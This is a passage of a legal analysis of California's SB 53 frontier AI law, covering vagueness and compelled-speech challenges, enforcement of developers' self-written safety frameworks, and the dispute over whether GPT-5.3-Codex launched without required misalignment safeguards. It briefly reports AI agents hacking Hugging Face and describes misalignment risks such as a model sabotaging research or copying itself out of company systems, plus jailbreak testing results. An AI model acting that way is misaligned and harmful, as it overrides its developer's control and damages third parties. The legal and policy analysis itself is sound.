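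The closest recent warning for California concerns its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's privacy law. The law barred online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this provision was probably too vague and kept it blocked, even though the law carried only civil penalties. The state had given sexual exploitation as an example of such harm. Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the panel, replied that this was an extreme case and that the harder questions were about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. A website with millions of young users could be liable because a regulator thought the harm to one of them was material.

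California also argued that the words "reason to know" cured the problem, since a business only had to act on what it already knew. Smith rejected this because a knowledge requirement helps only if it is clear what the business has to know. Similarly, adding an intent requirement to SB 53 would protect a company from liability for an honest accident, but it would not tell the company what an unclear clause required.

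SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is much more precise than "materially detrimental". It specifies how many casualties or how much property damage an incident must cause, and it lists the kinds of model behaviour that count. The required probability is uncertain. The statute covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, but people who build these models disagree about whether some of the risks are one in ten or one in a million. A developer could reasonably ask how small a chance has to be before it stops being material.

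This uncertainty matters less for the compliance duty, because if a framework promises a particular test, the Attorney General can prove the test did not take place without proving anything about the probability of a catastrophe. The state's terms matter more when the question is whether a document covers enough to count as a framework, or whether a statement about catastrophic risk was materially misleading. The word "approaches" is so undemanding that it will rarely catch anyone by surprise. But if the Attorney General claimed that a one-sentence description of how a company approaches outside testing was too short to comply, the company would have a respectable fair-notice defence, because the legislature wrote that word and neither the statute nor any state agency has explained how much description is enough.

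New York's phrase "in detail" is no more exact, though rules from its new office could improve notice there.

### What the court said about AB 2013

No court appears to have ruled on a vagueness challenge to SB 53. The nearest ruling came in *X.AI v. Bonta*, xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which requires a twelve-topic "high-level summary" of training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case went on, and rejected xAI's vagueness and free-speech claims for the time being. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from his order.

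xAI complained that the statute did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal pointed out that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that it had not shown the term to be ambiguous by the standards of the industry. The company also objected that the list of twelve topics was not exhaustive, so that it could not know what else it might have to disclose. Bernal answered that a law can be clear enough with no list of factors at all, so one with an incomplete list is probably clear enough too.

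Bernal left some questions open. The law seems to use both "training" data and "development" data, and he wanted more evidence about what the legislature intended and how the industry uses the words. xAI also asked whether it had to make disclosures for systems it had licensed from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself and had not said it had any such systems.

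The ruling helps California defend SB 53's publication duty, which also consists of a list of subjects. Bernal's remark about "dataset" gives a little support to the authorship argument, because he treated a company's fluent use of the word as evidence that the company understood it. If that inference holds for a term the legislature chose, it should be stronger for a term a developer chose and defined in its own framework. But understanding the word "dataset" is much easier than knowing how a whole commitment applies to a new model.

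The ruling is also preliminary. Bernal wrote that later evidence might lead to a different result, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a case guide from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, listed July deadlines for the state's brief and supporting briefs, with a decision expected later in the year.

xAI did win on one point that would matter to a developer thinking of challenging SB 53. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the court held that xAI had standing to sue before the state had taken any action against it. The company had published only a partial disclosure, and California would not promise to leave it alone. A developer whose framework was arguably too thin could probably get into court in the same way.

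### Whether a company can plead that its own text is vague

If the state sues a developer over an unclear sentence in its framework, the developer may argue that the sentence is too vague to enforce. The state could reply that the law itself is clear, since it tells the company to follow its own framework, and that any vagueness is in a private document. A court would probably not accept this reply completely, because the state is using the document to decide whether the company owes a penalty.

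Contract law gives the state a better argument. When a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts often choose the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. Section 1654 of California's Civil Code applies a version of this rule when other methods of interpretation leave a term uncertain. The reasoning carries over fairly well to frameworks, since the drafter could have prevented the uncertainty and the other side had no hand in the wording. But a framework is not a contract that anyone bargained for, and contract disputes normally end in compensation for a loss rather than a fine. Courts also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which favours the developer. It is hard to predict which approach a court would follow.

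In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a hotel company's argument that it had no fair notice of what data security measures the law required. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times and stolen data on more than 619,000 customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices. Because a court was interpreting the statute directly, Wyndham was entitled only to notice that its conduct *could* fall within the law, not to advance knowledge of the agency's detailed views. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to use firewalls and had allowed easily guessed passwords, and after the second break-in the company could hardly have been surprised that someone thought its security inadequate.

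*Wyndham* helps the state, but it also weakens the claim that companies need to write the rule. If a word as broad as "unfair" gives enough notice in a civil case, a statute requiring "reasonable care" in AI development might too, so SB 1047 might have survived a vagueness challenge.

*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) reached the opposite result. A file containing personal information on about 9,300 patients had leaked from a medical laboratory through a file-sharing program. The FTC ordered the laboratory to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order because it did not require the company to do or stop doing anything specific. The court imagined a later hearing in which the FTC's expert said the programme needed some measure and LabMD's expert said it didn't. The judge would have no way to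 choose between them and would end up managing the company's security.

*LabMD* was about how specific an order has to be, not whether a statute was vague, and the agency had written the order. A developer whose own framework promised only "reasonable" safeguards would still cite the case. The state could answer that the developer chose the word, but that wouldn't help a judge decide what safeguards are reasonable.

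### Three promises and one set of facts

Take the company with the untested filter again, and suppose that its framework contains one of these three invented clauses:

- **Firm:** "We will not release a model above our biological-weapons threshold until an outside laboratory has spent 200 hours trying to defeat the filter."
- **Aspirational:** "We aim to have outside experts test our safeguards before major releases."
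- **Discretionary:** "Before each release, our safety committee will decide whether the safeguards are sufficient."

The model is above the threshold. The company hired a laboratory, which had spent 40 hours on the filter when the committee met. The committee approved the safeguards and let the release go ahead.

Under the firm clause, the Attorney General needs the test result, the release date and the laboratory's timesheets. The company might argue about whether automated attacks count towards the 200 hours, but 40 hours is too few on any sensible reading, so a vagueness defence would fail.

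The aspirational clause requires only that the company aim to have the filter tested, and hiring the laboratory shows that it did. To prove a violation, the state would need evidence such as an internal email showing that the company never meant to let the test finish. If the Attorney General argued that "aim to" meant "must", the company could say, as the broadcasters did in *Fox*, that it had no warning of that reading.

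The discretionary clause required the committee to decide, and it did. The state could win if the committee had never met, and perhaps if the meeting had been a sham. To show that the committee decided wrongly, the state would have to prove that the safeguards were not "sufficient", which would lead to the same contest between experts as in *LabMD*.

The vaguer a clause in a developer's framework, the sooner the state's case fails, usually before the company needs to raise a constitutional defense. This is why the safety critics expect vague wording to protect developers. The harder constitutional cases involve a clause firm enough to impose a duty but unclear about when the duty applies.

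Real frameworks often use discretionary wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, shows how much discretion this leaves. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get past a safeguard on many different harmful requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that these did not block the launch and that the remaining risk was sufficiently minimised, partly because it had other layers of protection. That judgement may have been sound, and an Attorney General would find it very hard to prove that it broke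 the framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test, which involved attacks on simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

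Under the framework, a High cybersecurity rating leads to several safeguards. One protects against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this protection. Under the clause, the company must require safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means extensive use by its own staff.

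*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, that OpenAI broke SB 53 by launching the model without these safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It defended itself on the meaning of the framework and did not dispute that the framework was binding.

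OpenAI had addressed the issue in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards. It explained that it had meant to require them only when High capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so on its reading the framework did not require misalignment safeguards for the model.

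### Which reading is better

The Midas Project's reading fits the clause, which limits the duty to large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The drafters included that one condition, so they evidently could have added another. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Before there was any dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the clause the same reading, qualified with "probably".

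OpenAI's reading does have some basis in the framework, which sets out its rules in a table. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column describing the risk, which is that an autonomous model could get around the company's monitoring. The neighbouring column lists the safeguards under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so OpenAI can argue that a safeguard applies only when the risk beside it is present. It could also argue that "guidelines" are not promises, though the entries under that heading begin with the word "require".

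Another table in the framework, on long-range autonomy, makes the framework less clear. Its entry requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". OpenAI could argue that the entry concerns autonomous models, so autonomy is the trigger. The Midas Project could reply that the entry, read literally, requires only a High rating.

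The Midas Project seems to have the stronger argument, but the outcome is uncertain. The choice of reading would probably decide the case, because OpenAI came close to conceding the rest. It wrote in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this was therefore not adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it had them. It could still dispute whether its internal use was "large-scale", a term the clause does not define.

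Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitutes, backed by its own experts' judgement. Elsewhere in the system card, it wrote that the model's results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, however, is fairly good evidence for OpenAI. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reported that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing between stages.

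But the missing threshold has a legal effect however autonomous the model really is. The Midas Project reads the clause as a firm duty triggered by a High rating. OpenAI's reading makes it much more like the discretionary clause above, because the duty begins when the company's experts conclude that a model is autonomous enough. In that case, the state would have to prove those experts wrong about a quality that nobody could yet measure well.

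### Whether OpenAI could have claimed a lack of notice

The dispute counts against the simple version of the authorship argument, because an author can evidently fail to notice how its own words read. OpenAI wrote the clause, kept it for ten months and then announced that it did not clearly express what the company meant.

A vagueness defence would still have been difficult. By launch day OpenAI knew that readers might think the safeguards were compulsory, because it said so in the system card. It could have amended the framework first, put the safeguards in place or delayed the launch. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a case about a truck carrying dangerous chemicals through a busy tunnel, offers some support for this view. The Supreme Court thought it fair that someone who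 deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line. The comparison is imperfect because the rule in *Boyce* punished only knowing violations, while SB 53's compliance duty does not require knowledge. OpenAI would also have a stronger vagueness defence for any internal use before it noticed the problem.

A state-written standard might not have avoided the dispute, since a legislature could have written the same clause with the same gap. But OpenAI could have asked a regulator what a state-written clause meant, or waited for a rule clarifying it. It had nobody to ask about its own framework, though it could fix the wording itself.

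### What the Attorney General has done

When the dispute began, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no known public action against OpenAI over the GPT-5.3-Codex clause.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Bonta's office opened an investigation in September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes Bonta as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and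 Anthropic.

In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims of deceptive safety statements and a public nuisance. The announcement's summary of the case mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the suit is not yet evidence of how a court would read a framework. Public nuisance is an old legal claim that doesn't depend on what a company has promised, and it is much less specific than the clause OpenAI called ambiguous.

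A case based on the framework would need facts that OpenAI has not made public. US Representative Greg Casar asked for some of them in a letter to the company about the 2026 incidents: how it had classified the models involved under the Preparedness Framework, who had made that decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before testing began. He wrote that the company had not answered the same questions when he first asked them in August.

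## Compelled speech: a company's own framework compared with a state-prescribed certification

A clear law can still violate the First Amendment if it makes a company say something the state has no right to demand. Supporters of self-written frameworks can also argue that signing a state certificate makes a developer repeat words the state chose, whereas writing its own document lets it speak for itself. This argument is good against some certificates but poor against others, and it has very little to do with the duty to follow a framework once the company has published it.

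### How courts choose a level of review

The outcome of most compelled-speech cases depends on the level of scrutiny the court applies. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law makes someone deliver a particular message. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it loses if a less restrictive law would have served that interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, observe that laws rarely survive this test.

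Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on electric utilities advertising to promote electricity use, and set out what became the test for intermediate scrutiny. The law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose this in such ads. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that qualify for this test pass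 it.

A court therefore has to decide whether the speech is commercial and, if so, whether it is factual and uncontroversial. Speech is plainly commercial when it only proposes a sale. In closer cases, courts ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

The "uncontroversial" requirement became much more important after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion is controversial.

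Lower courts have not settled whether a scientific dispute counts as a controversy. Sokhansanj and Arnold compare two lines of cases. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about mobile phone radiation. The court acknowledged disagreement about the danger but saw no heated political controversy. Courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. People who study AI disagree at least as much about the chance of a catastrophe, and their disagreement is political as well as scientific. A compelled statement about that chance would probably not qualify for *Zauderer* review, though a statement about which tests a company ran might.

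Some businesses, including xAI in its challenge to AB 2013, argue that *Zauderer* should apply only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising. This remains a minority view. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that accepting it would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures.

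### What a certification makes a company say

Under a certification law, the state writes a standard, the company decides whether its model meets it, and an officer signs a statement that it does. SB 1047's statements of compliance would have worked roughly this way. Suppose the required statement is "This model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophe." The officer may believe that nobody can yet estimate the risk, or that concern about catastrophe is overblown, but must still sign to release the model, and so adopts both the state's terms and its conclusion.

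The closest case is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which concerned minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. Federal law required companies that used these minerals to investigate whether their purchases had helped fund armed groups. A company that could not rule this out for a product had to state, in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and on its own website, that the product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

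The court held, over a dissent, that requiring this sentence violated the First Amendment. JD Supra's *SEC’s Conflict Mineral Rule Disclosure Requirement Unconstitutional Again* quotes its reasons. The description was "hardly factual and non-ideological", since it made a company tell consumers that its goods were ethically tainted. The SEC could also offer only conjecture that the label would reduce the harm in the Congo. The court also thought that *Zauderer* did not reach beyond advertising and labels at the point of sale. If the Ninth Circuit took that view, *Zauderer* would not cover a framework on a company's website.

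But most of the conflict minerals rule survived, and companies still had to investigate and report. Arnold & Porter's *DC Circuit Reaffirms Its Decision on SEC’s Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) explains that the court's original decision had objected only to the required description. This fits the supporters' argument well, because the SEC could make a company describe its inquiry but not pass moral judgment on its own products.

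One weakness in the comparison with AI certificates is that the conflict minerals label was an admission of guilt, whereas a safety certificate is closer to self-praise. A company that already advertises its model as safe loses little by having to certify it. The case is most useful to a developer that sincerely rejects the state's way of thinking about the danger, or to one challenging a law that makes developers label their own models hazardous.

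The supporters' argument hardly applies to certificates showing that a company has obeyed a rule about conduct. Branum (2025), in *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, separates such proof from opinions. One example is a law requiring data centres to get at least half their power from renewable sources. If the state can impose that requirement, it can ask for documents showing that the company met it, and Branum expects courts to review such a demand leniently. By the same reasoning, a state that required 200 hours of outside testing could probably make an officer certify that the 200 hours took place.

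The table uses two invented certificates and an invented sentence from a framework. The last row is a prediction, since no court has ruled on any of the three.

| | Certificate of a judgement | Certificate of a fact | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company says | "This model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophe" | "An outside laboratory tested this model for 200 hours" | "Outside experts test our models above this threshold" |
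| Who chooses the subject | State | State | State |
| Who sets the standard | State | State | Company |
| Who chooses the words | State | State | Company |
| Likely review | Intermediate or strict | Lenient | Depends on the passage |

Requiring a company to publish its own framework is easier to defend than compelling it to state a judgement, but not obviously easier than compelling it to state a fact, even though the state chooses every word of the factual statement.

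### How much it helps to choose the words

The state still picks the ten subjects of a framework and requires the company to speak. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) suggests that a company's control over the wording may not be enough to avoid a compelled speech problem. The case concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year. Among other things, companies had to state whether their terms of service defined hate speech, disinformation, extremism and several other categories, and provide any definitions.

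California defended AB 587 much as it would defend SB 53, by pointing out that the law didn't make any company adopt a policy on hate speech. A company could write whatever definition it liked, or report that it had none. A trial judge accepted this and applied *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit reversed, because it thought a company would reveal its opinion on a contentious subject even by reporting only that it had chosen not to define the term. The freedom to have no policy did not make the report commercial speech, so the court applied strict scrutiny and held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment.

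*X Corp.* weakens one of the state's better replies to the free-speech critics, which is that a developer is free to say in its framework that it considers loss of control a fantasy. Under that decision, forcing the developer to state its opinion may itself be a First Amendment injury.

One passage in the decision also helps California. The court wrote that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies "may be commercial speech", and distinguished them from the company's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. In a footnote, it left undecided whether California could require a company to disclose its terms and describe how it enforced them, as long as the law did not require disclosures about particular categories of content. X Corp. had not appealed over a separate duty to post its terms of service publicly, so that duty stayed in force. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit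 Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks that duty also has serious constitutional defects.

The court's other important ruling that year, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), came earlier in the litigation over the state's children's privacy law. The law required businesses to write a report on each online service that children were likely to use, covering eight factors, such as whether the design could expose children to harmful content. They then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks before children could use the service. Smith, who also wrote *X Corp.*, held that this made companies "opine on" harm to children and, in effect, censor material for the state. He applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked. The reports were confidential, but the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government.

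This reasoning appears to threaten SB 53, which also makes companies identify a risk, assess it and describe how they will reduce it, but Smith qualified it. He wrote that requiring companies to measure and disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem". He objected to this law because the risk it covered was exposure to disfavoured speech. He contrasted its reports with another California privacy rule, which requires companies to count the requests they receive to delete or correct personal data.

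SB 53 falls between those examples. Stealing model weights is not speech, and a model's unsupervised attack on a computer network is not speech in any ordinary sense. A developer has a better argument that speech is involved in the case of biological weapons, because the danger begins when a model answers someone's question, and the usual safeguard is to block the answer. The state would reply that it is worried about mass killing, not about readers encountering an upsetting idea. That reply seems strong, but to accept it a court would still have to treat some of a model's output differently from the material in *NetChoice*.

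### The publication duty

The publication duty carries most of SB 53's constitutional risk because it directly orders companies to speak. The state would want a court to treat a framework as commercial speech. It has some evidence that developers have an economic motive to publish, since several did so before any law required it, and business customers may well want to know how a supplier tests its models and guards against theft.

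That may not be enough, because a framework is not an advertisement and mainly describes dangers to the public, most of whom will never buy anything from the developer. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial whenever it might influence a customer. It gave the example of a law requiring a social media company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Some users would care about those affiliations, but calling the disclosure commercial for that reason would be absurd.

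A court would probably have to separate facts from opinions in what companies say under the publication duty. A statement in a framework that only 12 employees can copy the model weights is a factual claim about how the company runs its business. A description of the laboratory tasks used to test a model is also factual, even if experts disagree about how informative the tasks are. But "we consider the remaining risk acceptable" is an opinion on one of the most disputed questions in the field. The transparency report is more open to a compelled-speech challenge than the framework, because its summaries of risk assessments are fairly similar to the reports in *NetChoice*.

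The state also has a stronger case when it requires a company to publish an existing policy than when it requires the company to create one. SB 53 partly required Anthropic and OpenAI to keep publishing frameworks they already had, but a developer that had never written a framework had to form positions on ten subjects and publish them. The duty to justify a material modification may be even harder to defend, because the court in *X Corp.* gave more protection to a company's reasons for its policies than to the policies themselves. That would be a problem for California, because the duty is supposed to discourage developers from quietly weakening their promises.

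If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing the deaths of more than 50 people would surely be a compelling interest. In *X Corp.* the state did not argue that its law could pass strict scrutiny, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a serious defence would fare. But courts also want evidence that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it, and nobody can identify an AI catastrophe that a published framework prevented.

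A developer could then propose less restrictive alternatives. One is a confidential report, although, as Smith noted, secrecy makes a disclosure less useful to the public. Another is to regulate the dangerous conduct directly, for example by requiring developers to test a model before releasing it, which wouldn't compel them to express an opinion. A challenger could therefore attack SB 53 by pointing to the design it replaced, a standard written by the state. California would have to answer with the working group's argument that the state doesn't yet know enough to write a good standard.

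The mixture of fact and opinion at least makes it harder to strike down the whole duty. Someone bringing a facial challenge under the First Amendment must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The reporting requirements in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* failed because they raised the same problem for every company. A developer suing over SB 53 would have to explain why describing its defences against theft raises the same problem as giving its opinion on loss of control. The developer might do better to challenge only the requirements that call for opinions.

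The argument that framework laws are less exposed to compelled-speech challenges is therefore partly right. Letting developers choose their own words spares them from endorsing the state's conclusion, which was the problem in the conflict minerals case, but it doesn't justify making them address a contested subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect the disclosures to products and avoid imposing the government's framing. How a law is drafted matters more here than who writes the disclosure, because a certification requirement could follow all of that advice and a framework law could ignore it.

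### The compliance duty

Following a framework mostly requires conduct rather than speech, such as running a test or delaying a release. The government routinely regulates such conduct without raising a free-speech problem. The difficulty is that the rule comes from a document the state forced the company to write.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991) is the best precedent for enforcing the promises in a company's own safety framework. During Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, Dan Cohen, a campaign worker for one party, gave reporters from two newspapers court records about the other party's candidate for lieutenant governor. The reporters promised not to name Cohen as their source. Their editors overruled them and printed his name, and his employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation.

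The Supreme Court rejected the newspapers' argument that the First Amendment protected them because they had published the truth about an election. It said that Minnesota's law "simply requires those making promises to keep them", whether they are newspapers or anybody else. The papers, not the state, had limited what they could print by making the promise, so the restrictions were "self-imposed".

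That reasoning fits SB 53, because the Attorney General would be holding the developer to a commitment it chose to make. If the First Amendment lets a court enforce a promise not to publish true information, it should also let a court enforce a promise to test a filter, which restricts much less speech or none.

The developer can reply that the reporters were free to refuse Cohen's terms and go without his documents, while a large frontier developer has to publish a framework. On this view, a promise that the law requires is not self-imposed in the way the Court meant. California can answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach but lets it decide how much to promise. That is a fair answer to a developer that volunteered a demanding test, but it depends on the statute's weak wording. If the state required firm and detailed commitments, as safety critics would like, developers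 could more plausibly argue that the state had dictated the promise.

Another difference is that Minnesota's rule on promises applied to everyone in the state, while SB 53 applies to a handful of companies. Cohen also sought compensation for losing his job, whereas the Attorney General would seek a penalty for a breach that may have hurt nobody. The Supreme Court said that the form of payment made no difference when a law was general, so a developer would try to argue that the penalty does matter here because SB 53 is not general. These differences could matter if the promise concerns what a model may say, but they matter little if it concerns pure conduct such as laboratory tests, which the state can regulate without relying on *Cohen*.

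Courts have already considered a similar duty in the children's privacy law, which required online businesses to "enforce published terms, policies, and community standards established by the business". California argued that companies could set any policies they wished and only had to follow them. The district court rejected that argument in its first order, in 2023, holding that the required commitment itself interfered with a platform's right to remove one post and leave up a similar one. The Ninth Circuit vacated that part of the injunction in 2024. Smith observed that the provision did not necessarily affect protected speech in most of its applications, since it covered many businesses and many kinds of policy.

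NetChoice then narrowed its challenge to content policies and community standards, and won again. In the Northern District of California's *Netchoice v. AG California* (2025), the state cited *Cohen* and argued that it was only making companies honour their promises to users. The judge answered that *Cohen* had nothing to do with content policies and that California had cited no authority for treating such a policy as a contract. The judge also reasoned that making a platform enforce its rules "to the satisfaction of the State" would stop it using its own editorial judgement on individual posts. The state did not appeal on this point, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed the provision as blocked the following March.

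This case is the closest there has been to a test of SB 53's compliance duty, and California lost. But the ruling covers only policies about what content to permit. It doesn't establish that a state can't enforce a company's promise to encrypt its files, and most promises in a safety framework are more like that promise than like a content policy.

The uncertain cases involve filters on a model's answers. Suppose a framework says that a model will refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens. If the state fined the developer because the model answered a borderline question from a vaccine researcher, a court would have to decide which answers the developer should have allowed. The developer could argue that choosing which answers to allow is editorial judgement. In a16z's panel discussion, Kedem pointed out that restrictions on a model's answers are usually deliberate choices by its developer,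 while Mezzina described the opposing argument, that building a model is basically building a machine. Courts have not settled this, so California would be wise to bring its first case over a missed test or stolen model weights.

For most promises, the compliance duty is thus at low risk from a free-speech challenge, but the older design, in which the state writes the rule, is at least as safe on this duty. A state-written requirement to spend 200 hours testing a filter would regulate the same conduct, and the state would not have to explain why it may enforce a promise it compelled.

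### The false-statement ban

False or misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection under *Central Hudson*. If a developer's sales page tells hospitals that outside experts have tested a filter when they haven't, California can punish the statement without passing any of the three tests. Claims about compliance with a framework will often be easy to check, because they concern what the company did.

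Many statements covered by SB 53 are harder to classify. A chief executive may discuss catastrophic risk in an essay, in a podcast or before a legislative committee, without trying to sell anything. California's courts take a broad view of commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that it included press releases and letters in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories, because the company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The decision was four to three, though, and a federal court would not have to follow it.

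Falsity alone does not remove a noncommercial statement's First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, though the justices accepted that governments can punish fraud and lies to officials. SB 53 is therefore easy to defend when applied to a company that sends false information to the Office of Emergency Services. It is harder to defend when applied to an executive who tells an interviewer that the danger is tiny, because the state would be punishing a view in a public debate and courts might apply strict scrutiny.

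The good-faith exception only partly solves this problem, because a sincere but unreasonable opinion could still lead to a penalty. The First Amendment is stricter in some other settings, such as libel suits by public officials, who must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A court might read a similar requirement into SB 53 for non-commercial statements about risk, or limit the ban to specific factual claims.

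A company's authorship of its framework doesn't lower the exposure here either. A certification law could contain the same ban, and a false certificate sent to a regulator would be among the easiest statements to punish. A framework law has one modest practical benefit, which is that it makes the company put its promise in writing and so gives the court something definite to compare with a later claim of compliance. This helps the court judge a claim like "we followed our framework", but not one like "our models are not dangerous".

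## What the 2026 disclosure rulings mean for published frameworks

SB 53's publication duty makes developers report both what they do and what they think might happen. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that together require both kinds of reporting. It let the state keep collecting facts about companies' own emissions but blocked the reports that required forecasts. Nine days later, the same court heard xAI's appeal over AB 2013, the training-data law. Both cases concern the line between facts and forecasts, which would probably decide a compelled-speech challenge over a safety framework, though neither case is about one.

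### The climate ruling

Governor Newsom signed both climate laws in October 2023. Scott Wiener, who later carried SB 53, wrote SB 253. It requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 applies above $500 million and requires a report every two years on the financial risks the company faces from climate change and what it is doing about them. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

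SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 emissions come from things the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those from a supplier's factory or from customers using its products. Companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2 from 2026 and were to report Scope 3 from 2027.

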